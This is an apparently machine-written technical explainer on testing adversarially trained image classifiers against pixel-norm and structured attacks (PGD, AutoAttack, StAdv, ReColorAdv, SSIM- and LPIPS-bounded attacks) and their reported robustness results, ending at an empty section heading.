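# Testing adversarially trained image classifiers against structured perturbations

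## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and norm-bounded attacks

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered on purpose so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on such altered pictures. They usually limit the alterations so that no pixel changes by more than a small amount. But many changes that leave a picture recognisable are large by that measure, such as a slight rotation or a shift of a few pixels. It is an open empirical question whether a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes also withstands changes that follow the picture's shapes, colours, edges or spatial frequencies, and the answer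 depends a good deal on how the test is set up.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an early deep network, classified correctly, and added perturbations too faint to notice. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, one of their networks still classified about half the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them. Adversarial perturbations with roughly a sixteenth of that noise's standard deviation reduced a network's accuracy to zero.

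An attacker finds such a perturbation by optimisation. Write x for the picture, y for its correct label, θ for the network's internal parameters and δ for the perturbation, which has one number for every pixel value. The loss L measures how badly the network does on the correct label. It is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.6. The attack is then the problem

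maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation and ε, the budget, is the largest size the attacker may use. Researchers call the set of allowed changes, together with what the attacker knows about the network, the threat model. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem the other way round and searched for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Most later work fixes the budget first, because that allows a comparison of different networks under the same attack.

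The size of a perturbation can be measured in several ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose a picture has only four grey pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Raising two of them by 0.01 and lowering the other two by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.02. Raising only one pixel by 0.02 gives 0.02 for both norms. An L2 budget of 0.02 therefore permits both perturbations, while an L-infinity budget of 0.01 permits only the first.

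Budgets such as 4/255 are written as fractions of 255 because an ordinary 8-bit image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets each of these values move up or down by at most four levels, about 1.6% of the range. For example, a value of 128 may end up anywhere from 124 to 132.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, an attacker can raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε. This increases the sum by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. An image from CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, has 3,072 values.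 With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.1, the sum grows by more than 9, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

Goodfellow and colleagues treated a deep network as roughly a single weighted sum for inputs close to a given picture. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased. It then, in a single step, moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

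### Projected gradient descent

A single large step can overshoot because the gradient changes as the image changes. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) replaced that step with many small ones, bringing the image back within the budget after each. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started the procedure from a random point within the budget and made it the standard attack, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD increases the loss, and "descent" refers to minimizing the loss with its sign reversed. After the random start, each round goes as follows.

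1. **Gradient.** Run the current picture through the network, compute the loss, and work backwards to its gradient with respect to every pixel value.
2. **Step.** Move the picture a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. Under an L-infinity budget only the sign of the gradient counts, and every value moves by the same amount. Under an L2 budget the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.
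3. **Projection.** Bring the perturbation back within the budget. For L-infinity, this means resetting any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value. For L2, it means shrinking the whole perturbation in proportion if its length exceeds ε.
4. **Clipping.** Reset any value below 0 or above 255 to the end of the scale, so that the result is still a valid image.

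Suppose a pixel has a value of 200, the budget is 4 levels and the step size is 2. If the random start moves the pixel to 201 and the gradient is positive at both steps, the first step raises it to 203 and the second to 205, which projection reduces to 204. A pixel that began at 253 could reach 257 under the budget, but clipping limits it to 255.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation in the allowed set, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different places but at very similar loss values, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This evidence is for L-infinity balls (all images within a given L-infinity distance of an original) and may not apply to other sets of perturbations.

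### What adversarial training aims at

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures altered by their one-step method. On MNIST this cut the error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. The gain was fragile. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network trained this way learns the peculiarities of the one-step attack and has no resistance to PGD. Their own version sets two optimisations against each other:

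minimise over θ the average, over pictures x with labels y, of { the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) }.

The inner maximum is the attack, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, which is an L-infinity ball in their experiments. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked images. In practice, a developer takes a batch of training images, runs a few steps of PGD on each against the current network, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, and repeats with the next batch.

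For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. The trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, against 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share of all test images it still classified correctly under attack, was 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still call adversarial training the most effective empirical defence, but note drawbacks in the computation it requires, the loss of accuracy on clean images and the absence of any formal guarantee.

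Under this formula, training aims to keep the correct label throughout a ball of one shape and one radius around each natural image. Errors outside the ball add nothing to the quantity being minimised, so any stability there is a by-product. Mądry and colleagues wrote that S should capture perceptual similarity, but they used the L-infinity ball as a well-studied stand-in and left more comprehensive notions to future research. Even a small increase in the radius can cause many more errors. Their MNIST network, trained at a budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply soon after the attack exceeded that value. Inside the ball, robustness depends on how well PGD finds the worst case during training and how well the network generalises from training images to new ones.

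### Access to the network

A white-box attack uses the target network's gradients. A transfer attack builds the altered image on a different network, then tries it on the target in the hope that both make the same mistake. Szegedy and colleagues found that these images often fool the target, even when the two networks were trained on separate halves of the data.

Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct attacks against defended networks, and sometimes too weak to be informative. When Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD directly on their CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 50.0%. Adversarial images generated on an independently trained copy of the network left accuracy at 64.2%. Images generated on a copy without adversarial training left it at 86.0%, barely below the accuracy on clean images, so that test alone would have made the network seem almost immune.

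White-box attacks can also give misleading results. Some defences make the network's gradients useless to the attacker but leave the network as vulnerable as before, which Goodfellow (2018) calls gradient masking in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. A typical symptom is that gradient-based attacks fail while adversarial images made for other models still fool the network.

### AutoAttack

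By 2020, many published defences had reported robustness based on a poorly tuned PGD attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no gradient to follow. Multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions.

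Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with the same settings for every network. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which begins with large steps, halves the step size when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's by the spread among the top scores, so that rescaling the outputs has no effect. The table gives Croce and Hein's results for an adversarially trained network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, under an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The network classified 63.4% of the clean images correctly.

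| Attack | How it searches | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows gradients to raise the loss on the correct label | 31.0% |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Follows gradients towards each of nine wrong labels in turn | 27.7% |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches each of nine wrong labels | 28.4% |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries, and sees only the output scores | 46.8% |
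| AutoAttack | Counts an image as correct only if it survives all four | 27.6% |

On this network, the combined attack is barely stronger than its best single attack. The extra computation is worthwhile against defences that defeat one kind of search. For one CIFAR-10 defence in the same study, APGD with cross-entropy left 89.5% of images correctly classified, while APGD with DLR left none. AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 defended networks, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, and it became the standard scoring method of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models.

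Many papers on attacks instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacked images that end up misclassified. The two figures don't always add up to 100%, because studies differ on whether to count images that were already misclassified before the attack. For the ImageNet network in the table, these made up 36.6% of the images.

However, AutoAttack's threat model is still defined by the norm. All four component attacks search the same norm ball, so a robust accuracy of 27.6% at 4/255 describes the network's behaviour only within that ball.

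### Why pixel distance and appearance come apart

A row of pixels that crosses a sharp edge from black to white might have the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. Shifting the row one place to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1. The edge looks the same, but one pixel has gone from white to black, so the L-infinity distance between the two rows is 1, the largest possible.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) measured how far slight rotation and shifting moved two small photographs, of a dog and a horse, from the originals. Both animals were still easy to recognise, but a network classified the dog as a cat and the horse as a truck. The L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43. Common budgets for images of this size are 8/255 (about 0.03) for L-infinity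 and 0.5 for L2. Both distances were more than 25 times these budgets, so the altered photographs would not count as adversarial examples under the usual definition.

Raising the perturbation budget enough to include images such as the rotated dog does not help, because the budget would then also include a blank image, which no classifier can be expected to label correctly. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey.

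A perturbation with a small norm can also change what people see. In an online study of handwritten digits, Sharif and colleagues altered about 4% of the pixels, choosing the changes to mislead people as well as the network, and participants then named the correct digit 3% of the time. This happens partly because a norm gives every pixel the same weight, whereas people rely heavily on edges and other salient regions, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes. Sharif and colleagues added that adversarial examples in earlier papers may well have been imperceptible, but that a small norm alone does not make them so.

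### Structured attacks

In a structured attack, the attacker picks a transformation that follows the structure of the image and searches over its settings, instead of adding an independent number to every pixel value. In a simple example from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), the attacker rotates the image and then shifts it horizontally and vertically. This requires choosing three numbers, compared with 3,072 for a pixel attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker still tries to maximise the loss, but in these tests can only rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width and height.

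L-infinity adversarial training gave almost no protection against this attack. Trying 775 combinations of angle and shift for each CIFAR-10 image cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 80.2% to 6.0%, and that of an ordinary network from 92.6% to 2.8%. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one, with 1.2% accuracy against 26.0%. These figures are worst cases over the whole range, which includes rotations of 30 degrees that are easy to see. With shifts of up to three pixels and no rotation, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 59.0% accuracy. Following the gradient, which works very well inside a pixel ball, was less effective than trying the 775 combinations, and lowered the same network's accuracy only to 33.2% under combined rotation and shift.

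Other structured attacks bend the image locally, remap its colours, disturb its edges, or alter only certain spatial frequencies (the coarse or fine patterns of light and dark that make up a picture). In all of them, the allowed changes follow features of the image, so the picture keeps its visual form. Some also stay within a pixel budget and inside the ball that adversarial training covers. If a trained network fails against one of those, the training has not done what it was meant to do. Others, like the rotations, go far outside the ball, where the training was never meant to protect the network.

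## Attacks that warp, recolour or stay within a perceptual distance

An attacker who can only rotate and shift a picture has three numbers to choose. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers devised attacks that have far more freedom but still aim to keep the picture recognisable. Some allow only one kind of change, such as StAdv, which moves pixels, and ReColorAdv, which changes colours. Others allow any change that keeps a score of visual similarity to the original within a limit. Most published results for these attacks are for networks from the same years and are now out of date, but researchers still use StAdv and ReColorAdv to test new networks.

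### StAdv: moving pixels along a flow field

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, an attack that gives each pixel its own small displacement (Δu, Δv). Together, these displacements form the flow field. The pixel at column u and row v of the new picture takes its value from column u + Δu and row v + Δv of the original. That position usually falls between pixels, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation, an average of the four surrounding pixels that gives nearer ones more weight.

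Suppose a pixel has the value 40, its right-hand neighbour has the value 200, and the attacker chooses Δu = 0.25 and Δv = 0. The new value is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 200 = 80, so moving a quarter of a pixel changes the value by 40 levels. In a patch of uniform colour, the same movement changes nothing. The interpolation weights vary continuously with the displacement, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the flow field and adjust the field step by step. For a CIFAR-10 image, the flow field has 2,048 numbers, two for each pixel.

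The attack minimises the sum L_adv + τ · L_flow. The first term measures how far the network still is from the wrong label t that the attacker wants:

L_adv = max( max over i ≠ t of g(x′)ᵢ − g(x′)ₜ , 0 ),

where x′ is the warped picture and g(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for class i before conversion to a probability (its logit). This term falls to zero once class t has the highest score. The second term is the smoothness penalty:

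L_flow = sum over all pixels p and their neighbours q of √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² ).

If one pixel moves 0.5 to the right and its neighbour moves 0.2 to the right, the pair adds 0.3 to the penalty. If the whole picture slides sideways, every difference is zero, and so is the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages tearing and wobbling but does not limit how far pixels move. Xiao and colleagues set τ to 0.05 and used no fixed budget. Later studies usually added one to compare networks under the same attack.

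StAdv made ordinary CIFAR-10 networks give the attacker's chosen wrong label to about 99% of images. The largest displacements were usually along the edges of the main object. When Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw an original photograph beside its warped version, they picked the warped one as more realistic 47% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. Those warps only had to fool an ordinary ImageNet network, so the result is little evidence about the stronger warps that a defended network may require.

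Xiao and colleagues also tested StAdv on adversarially trained networks. Its success rate ranged from 28% to 50% across their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, it succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the fast gradient sign method. However, they appear to have generated the images using undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones. This is a transfer attack, which probably understates how vulnerable the defended networks are.

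In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity changes of 8/255, then attacked it with a version of StAdv limited to 1.6 pixels. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 14.0%, compared with 38.1% under the pixel attack used in training.

### ReColorAdv: one colour function for the whole picture

ReColorAdv, introduced in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), changes an image's colours without moving its pixels. The attacker chooses a single function f, which replaces each colour c with f(c) wherever it occurs. Pixels that shared a colour before the attack still share one afterwards, so uniform areas stay uniform and outlines stay in place. The attack can therefore make larger changes than a pixel attack before people notice.

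To make f adjustable, Laidlaw and Feizi place a regular lattice of points in the three-dimensional space of colours, and the attack decides where each lattice point moves. A colour between lattice points moves by a weighted average of the movements of the eight points around it. Two constraints apply to f:

- **Size.** No lattice colour g may move by more than a set amount along any axis of the colour space: |f(g)ₖ − gₖ| < εₖ for k = 1, 2, 3.
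- **Smoothness.** Neighbouring lattice colours g and h must move in nearly the same way: ‖(f(g) − g) − (f(h) − h)‖₂ ≤ ε_smooth. If green becomes lighter, yellow-green has to become lighter too.

The attack enforces the first constraint by clipping. The second is hard to enforce exactly, so the attack adds up these differences over the lattice, multiplies the sum by 0.05 and includes it in the loss as a penalty. Without the penalty, the attack could recolour many pixels almost independently, because the lattice has more than 16,000 points and a CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels. Even with the penalty, a fine lattice along the brightness axis sometimes turned the light parts of a white car green and the dark parts purple, so Laidlaw and Feizi made the lattice coarser along that axis.

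They tried the attack in two colour spaces. RGB (red, green and blue) matches human vision poorly, because equal distances in it can look very different. CIELUV separates brightness from hue and spaces colours so that distance roughly follows perceived difference. The RGB version could change each channel by 0.1, or about 25/255, three times the common L-infinity budget. It left bright green patches in an example where the CIELUV version looked natural. The CIELUV version was also the stronger attack, lowering the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 92.2% to 3.0%, compared with 5.9% for RGB. Converting pictures to greyscale before classification did not help, since the attack can still change brightness.

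Networks trained against small pixel changes resist recolouring fairly well on CIFAR-10. Laidlaw and Feizi's pixel-trained network kept 50.6% accuracy under the CIELUV recolouring attack, compared with 30.6% under the pixel attack it was trained on. On larger photographs, recolouring lowered accuracy more than pixel changes did. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021) tested an L-infinity-trained network on ImageNet-100, a subset with every tenth ImageNet category. The network kept 55.7% accuracy under pixel changes of 4/255 but 37.5% under ReColorAdv.

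### Combining pixel, spatial and colour changes

A picture may stay recognisable after small amounts of noise, warping or recolouring, or all three together. Jordan and colleagues built a framework for combining such changes, in which each kind is a layer with its own limit. One layer changes any pixel value by up to 8/255, another rotates the picture by up to 7.5 degrees or shifts it by up to 3.2 pixels, and a third applies a flow field. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. PGD adjusts the settings of all layers together, bringing each back within its limit after every step.

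The layers complement each other because they work in different parts of the picture. A flow field has almost no effect on a clear sky but can greatly change pixel values along the outline of a roof. Additive noise works equally well anywhere, but changes each pixel by only a few levels. Jordan and colleagues proved that if a picture contains both a low-contrast and a high-contrast area, combining the layers can produce pictures that neither could produce alone.

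Laidlaw and Feizi added ReColorAdv to an earlier framework that had no colour layer. They also proved that combining a brightness change with small additions to each pixel allows perturbations that neither allows alone. For example, if two pixels have the value 0.8, darkening the picture by 10% turns both into 0.72, and adding 0.03 to the first raises it to 0.75. Additions limited to 0.03 could not have lowered a pixel from 0.8 to 0.72, and a brightness change alone would have kept the two pixels equal.

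Jordan and colleagues then trained networks against one kind of change and attacked them with another. The network trained against StAdv classified 23.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under StAdv but only 0.4% under the pixel attack, compared with 0.0% for an undefended network. The network trained against pixel changes classified 14.0% correctly under StAdv, compared with 1.8% for the undefended one. Its accuracy was 5.4% when pixel changes were combined with StAdv and 18.7% when they were combined with rotation and shifting. The 18.7% may overstate its robustness, because Engstrom and colleagues found that following gradients is a poor way to search over rotations.

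Laidlaw and Feizi repeated the comparison with colour included. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and the CIELUV version of ReColorAdv. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on a clean picture and its perturbed version.

| Network trained against | No attack | Pixel changes | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All three together |
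|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel changes | 84.8% | 30.6% | 16.0% | 50.6% | 2.2% |
| StAdv | 82.7% | 0.5% | 26.2% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 45.8% | 0.2% |
| Pixel changes, with TRADES | 84.4% | 53.6% | 26.6% | 59.2% | 5.7% |

Training on one type of change mostly left a network vulnerable to the others, although pixel training protected against recolouring better than training on ReColorAdv itself did. Training on ReColorAdv or StAdv gave very little protection against pixel changes. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that pixel changes and recolouring have more in common with each other than with StAdv, because both alter each pixel in place, whereas StAdv moves features from one pixel to another. The TRADES network did best against nearly every attack, including StAdv, but it was also larger than the other networks, so the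 training method may not fully explain its results.

The combined attack is stronger partly because it allows more change, so Jordan and colleagues checked whether it also distorts the picture more. They used SSIM and LPIPS, which are 1 and 0 respectively for identical pictures. On a network trained against both types of change, pixel changes of 8/255 left 36.1% accuracy with an average SSIM of 0.982. Adding a flow of up to 0.4 pixels lowered accuracy to 22.8% but distorted the pictures slightly less by both scores, with average SSIM rising to 0.984. At the full 1.6 pixels, accuracy fell to 9.7% and both scores got worse.

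Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, included StAdv and ReColorAdv, at their original strengths, in tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ten ImageNet categories. They describe adversarial training as generalising poorly to attacks it did not include, and they prove a bound that helps to explain why. The bound uses the farthest that each attack can move the network's class scores, averaged over images. Leaving aside sampling error, the network's losses under two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of the two averages. Ordinary training on one attack does not directly limit how far the other can move the scores. Penalising this movement during L2 training improved accuracy against StAdv, which the training had not included.

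### Attacks bounded by SSIM

Every new transformation needs its own limit, and a flow of 1.6 pixels is hard to compare with a colour change of 0.06. A similarity measure offers one scale for all of them. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures x and y by their average brightness, their contrast and the pattern of light and dark. In the form that Hameed and György (2021) used in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, it is the product of two fractions:

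SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2covₓᵧ + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂).

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ is the standard deviation, and cov is the covariance, which is high when the two pictures are light and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. For pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, they are 0.0001 and 0.0009. Standard implementations compute the score in small windows across the picture and average the results. For colour pictures, Hameed and György average over the three channels.

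Four-pixel patches show how SSIM differs from a norm. For a patch with an edge (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8), brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98. Alternately raising and lowering pixels by 0.1 has the same L-infinity and L2 size but gives 0.95. The same alternating pattern on a uniform grey patch of 0.5 gives only 0.08, because it creates texture where there was none. SSIM therefore drops only slightly for brightness changes or for noise near strong edges, but drops sharply for noise on smooth surfaces, which roughly matches how people judge similarity.

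SSIM is a poor measure of similarity when image content moves. If the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 shifts one place to the right, the score falls to 0.65. Sharif and colleagues had already pointed out that SSIM fails under rotations and shifts, so an SSIM limit would exclude many harmless warps.

Hameed and György's attack adds a perturbation to the pixels, as PGD does, but constrains SSIM instead of a norm. Because SSIM is awkward to optimise directly, Hameed and György set a separate minimum for each of its two fractions, which behave better mathematically. The loss combines the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class with a penalty for each broken constraint. In each round, the attack adjusts the perturbation to lower the loss and raises the weight of any constraint that the image violates. One version starts from the unaltered image, and another starts from the result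 of the elastic net attack, an earlier method that keeps a mixture of the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the L2 norm small.

The MNIST network was trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. PGD limited to changes of that size succeeded on 7% of images, while both SSIM attacks succeeded on all or nearly all of them. More than 80% of the attacks still succeeded when the altered digit had to have an SSIM of at least 0.8, a level at which the digits were easy to read. The elastic net attack was about as successful overall, but its worst images were no longer recognisable as digits.

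The CIFAR-10 tests used three defended networks: Mądry and colleagues' own, one trained with a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, and one trained with feature scattering, which creates its training perturbations by disturbing the network's internal features. The feature-scattering network seemed by far the most robust, with 70.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 61.6% at 20/255. But the SSIM attacks succeeded against all three networks on every image tested.

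Any classifier fails if the picture changes enough, so a 100% success rate means little for an attack with no firm limit. The quality of the successful images is more informative. Against the feature-scattering network, 0.65% of the successful SSIM attacks produced a picture with an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 4.5% for the elastic net attack. When pictures had to have an SSIM of at least 0.9, the SSIM attack succeeded 20 percentage points more often than the elastic net attack. Hameed and György inspected the images themselves and chose 0.7 as the point above which they could recognise the object. They also noticed that changes could remain visible at 0.95, so a high SSIM indicated a recognisable picture but not necessarily an invisible change.

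They used the same score to expose a problem with large pixel budgets. At 20/255, PGD cut the accuracy of the network trained with less compute to under 9%, but some of the altered pictures of aeroplanes and deer looked like a frog, a dog or a bird. Counting these as errors makes the network seem worse than it is. A simple remedy is to keep the successful picture with the highest SSIM from all the steps of a PGD run. With a minimum SSIM of 0.8, this raised the success rate by about 6 to 11 percentage points.

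*RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has an average SSIM of 0.85 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. For images of this kind, a minimum SSIM of 0.7 would therefore fall between the 8/255 and 16/255 budgets. SSIM remains a common quality score for new attacks, for example in *Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026).

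### LPIPS: comparing pictures by a network's activations

SSIM uses a hand-designed formula. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead compares the activations, or layer outputs, that a neural network produces for each of the two pictures. A layer's activations form a grid with a list of numbers at each position, one per channel. Individual channels may respond to edges, textures or parts of objects.

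Laidlaw and colleagues compute the distance as follows. At each position of layer l they rescale the list of channel values to length 1, which gives ĝₗ(x). They then divide by the square root of the number of positions, wₗhₗ, so that a layer with a large grid does not dominate, and join all L layers into one long vector:

φ(x) = ( ĝ₁(x)/√(w₁h₁), …, ĝ_L(x)/√(w_Lh_L) ).

The LPIPS distance is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors:

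d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

The original LPIPS also gives each channel a weight learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left these weights out because LPIPS's designers had found that it works well without them. Values from the two versions are not comparable because their scales differ. With AlexNet as the measuring network, the unweighted distance uses five layers and cannot exceed about 3.2. A distance of 0.5, the bound in their main tests, corresponds to rotating the vector of channel values by about 13 degrees at every position in all five layers.

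Jordan and colleagues had already used LPIPS inside an attack in 2019. They searched for the misclassified picture with the smallest LPIPS distance from the original, and always found one for their pixel-trained network. When the attacker could warp the picture as well as add noise, the distance was about a third smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues turned the problem round and fixed the distance:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

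The loss L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class y. The attacker may change the pixels in any way, including noise, warping, recolouring and mixtures of these, as long as the measuring network's activations stay close to those for the original image. Checking this limit requires running a neural network, so the simple steps and projections of ordinary PGD no longer work. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed two ways around this problem.

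### Perceptual projected gradient descent

Perceptual PGD (PPGD) keeps the two stages of PGD, a step that raises the loss and a projection back into the allowed set.

For the step, PPGD treats both the loss and the activations as linear for small changes. Let ∇ be the gradient of the loss at the current picture and J the Jacobian of φ, a matrix that gives the rate at which each activation changes with each pixel value. A small change δ then raises the loss by about ∇ᵀδ and moves the picture a perceptual distance of about ‖Jδ‖₂. The best step of size η solves

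maximise ∇ᵀδ, subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η,

and points in the direction (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇. Suppose a picture had only two pixel values, that the activations reacted ten times as strongly to the first as to the second, and that the loss rose equally fast with either. Ordinary gradient ascent would change both by the same amount. The perceptual step changes the second value a hundred times as much as the first, and for the same perceptual distance raises the loss about five times as much.

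A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so JᵀJ would have more than 22 billion entries. PPGD avoids storing this matrix by using the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve large systems of linear equations, which requires only the products of JᵀJ with a few vectors v. To estimate Jv, the attack adds a tiny multiple of v to the picture and measures how the activations change. Ordinary backpropagation then multiplies the result by Jᵀ. The attack runs five iterations of the method per step, which gives an approximate solution.

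If the new picture is more than ε from the original, PPGD has to bring it back. There is no formula for the nearest allowed picture, so Laidlaw and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses Newton's method. It computes the direction in which the LPIPS distance shrinks fastest, moves just far enough that the distance should fall below ε, and repeats if necessary, usually taking two or three steps in all. The second uses bisection along the straight line between the altered picture and the original, halving the interval ten times to find the point where the distance equals ε.

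### The Lagrangian perceptual attack

The second method, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), lets the picture leave the allowed set during the search and charges a price for it:

maximise L(f(x′), y) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

Inside the limit the penalty is zero. Beyond it, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess distance, and the weight λ determines how fast. If λ is too small, the attack ends with a picture that is too different from the original. If it is too large, the attack can stall at the boundary. LPA therefore searches for a suitable weight:

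1. Add a little random noise to the picture and set λ to 0.01.
2. Follow the gradient of the whole expression for a fixed number of steps. A small trial movement shows how quickly LPIPS changes in that direction, and the attack scales each step accordingly. Steps begin at a perceptual length of ε and shrink to a tenth of that.
3. If the picture is outside the limit at the end of the run, multiply λ by 10. Run step 2 again, for five runs in total, so that λ can reach 100.
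4. If the final picture is still outside the limit, project it back as in PPGD.

With 40 steps per run and a separate measuring network, this takes around 600 forward and 400 backward passes for each picture.

The table gives Laidlaw and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100. The L-infinity column shows results for AutoAttack with a bound of 4/255. PPGD and LPA measure distance with AlexNet and have a bound of 0.5. The last two rows show networks from perceptual adversarial training, which trains on a faster variant of LPA.

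| Training | No attack | L-infinity | StAdv | ReColorAdv | PPGD | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 22.0% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, own activations | 72.6% | 45.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet activations | 75.7% | 46.8% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 31.1% | 1.6% |

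LPA reduced the most robust network in the study to 2.4% accuracy and the two networks trained against pixel-norm attacks to almost 0%. On CIFAR-10, the best network had 9.8% accuracy under LPA, and the L-infinity-trained network again had 0.0%.

PPGD and LPA search the same set of images, but the L2-trained network kept 22.0% accuracy under PPGD and 0.5% under LPA. The difference comes entirely from how well each attack searches that set. Testing with PPGD alone would have made the network look more robust than it was.

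At a bound of 0.5, LPA succeeded on 98.4% of images even against a network trained to resist it, so it hardly separates one network from another. Halving the bound lowered the success rate to 76.5%, which leaves more room for comparison. LPA can also mix different kinds of change, so a failure under it does not show which kind the network is sensitive to. StAdv and ReColorAdv are more useful for finding that out. All the PPGD and LPA figures come from networks trained by 2021, and do not show how the best defended models of 2025 or 2026 would do.

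### Which network measures the distance

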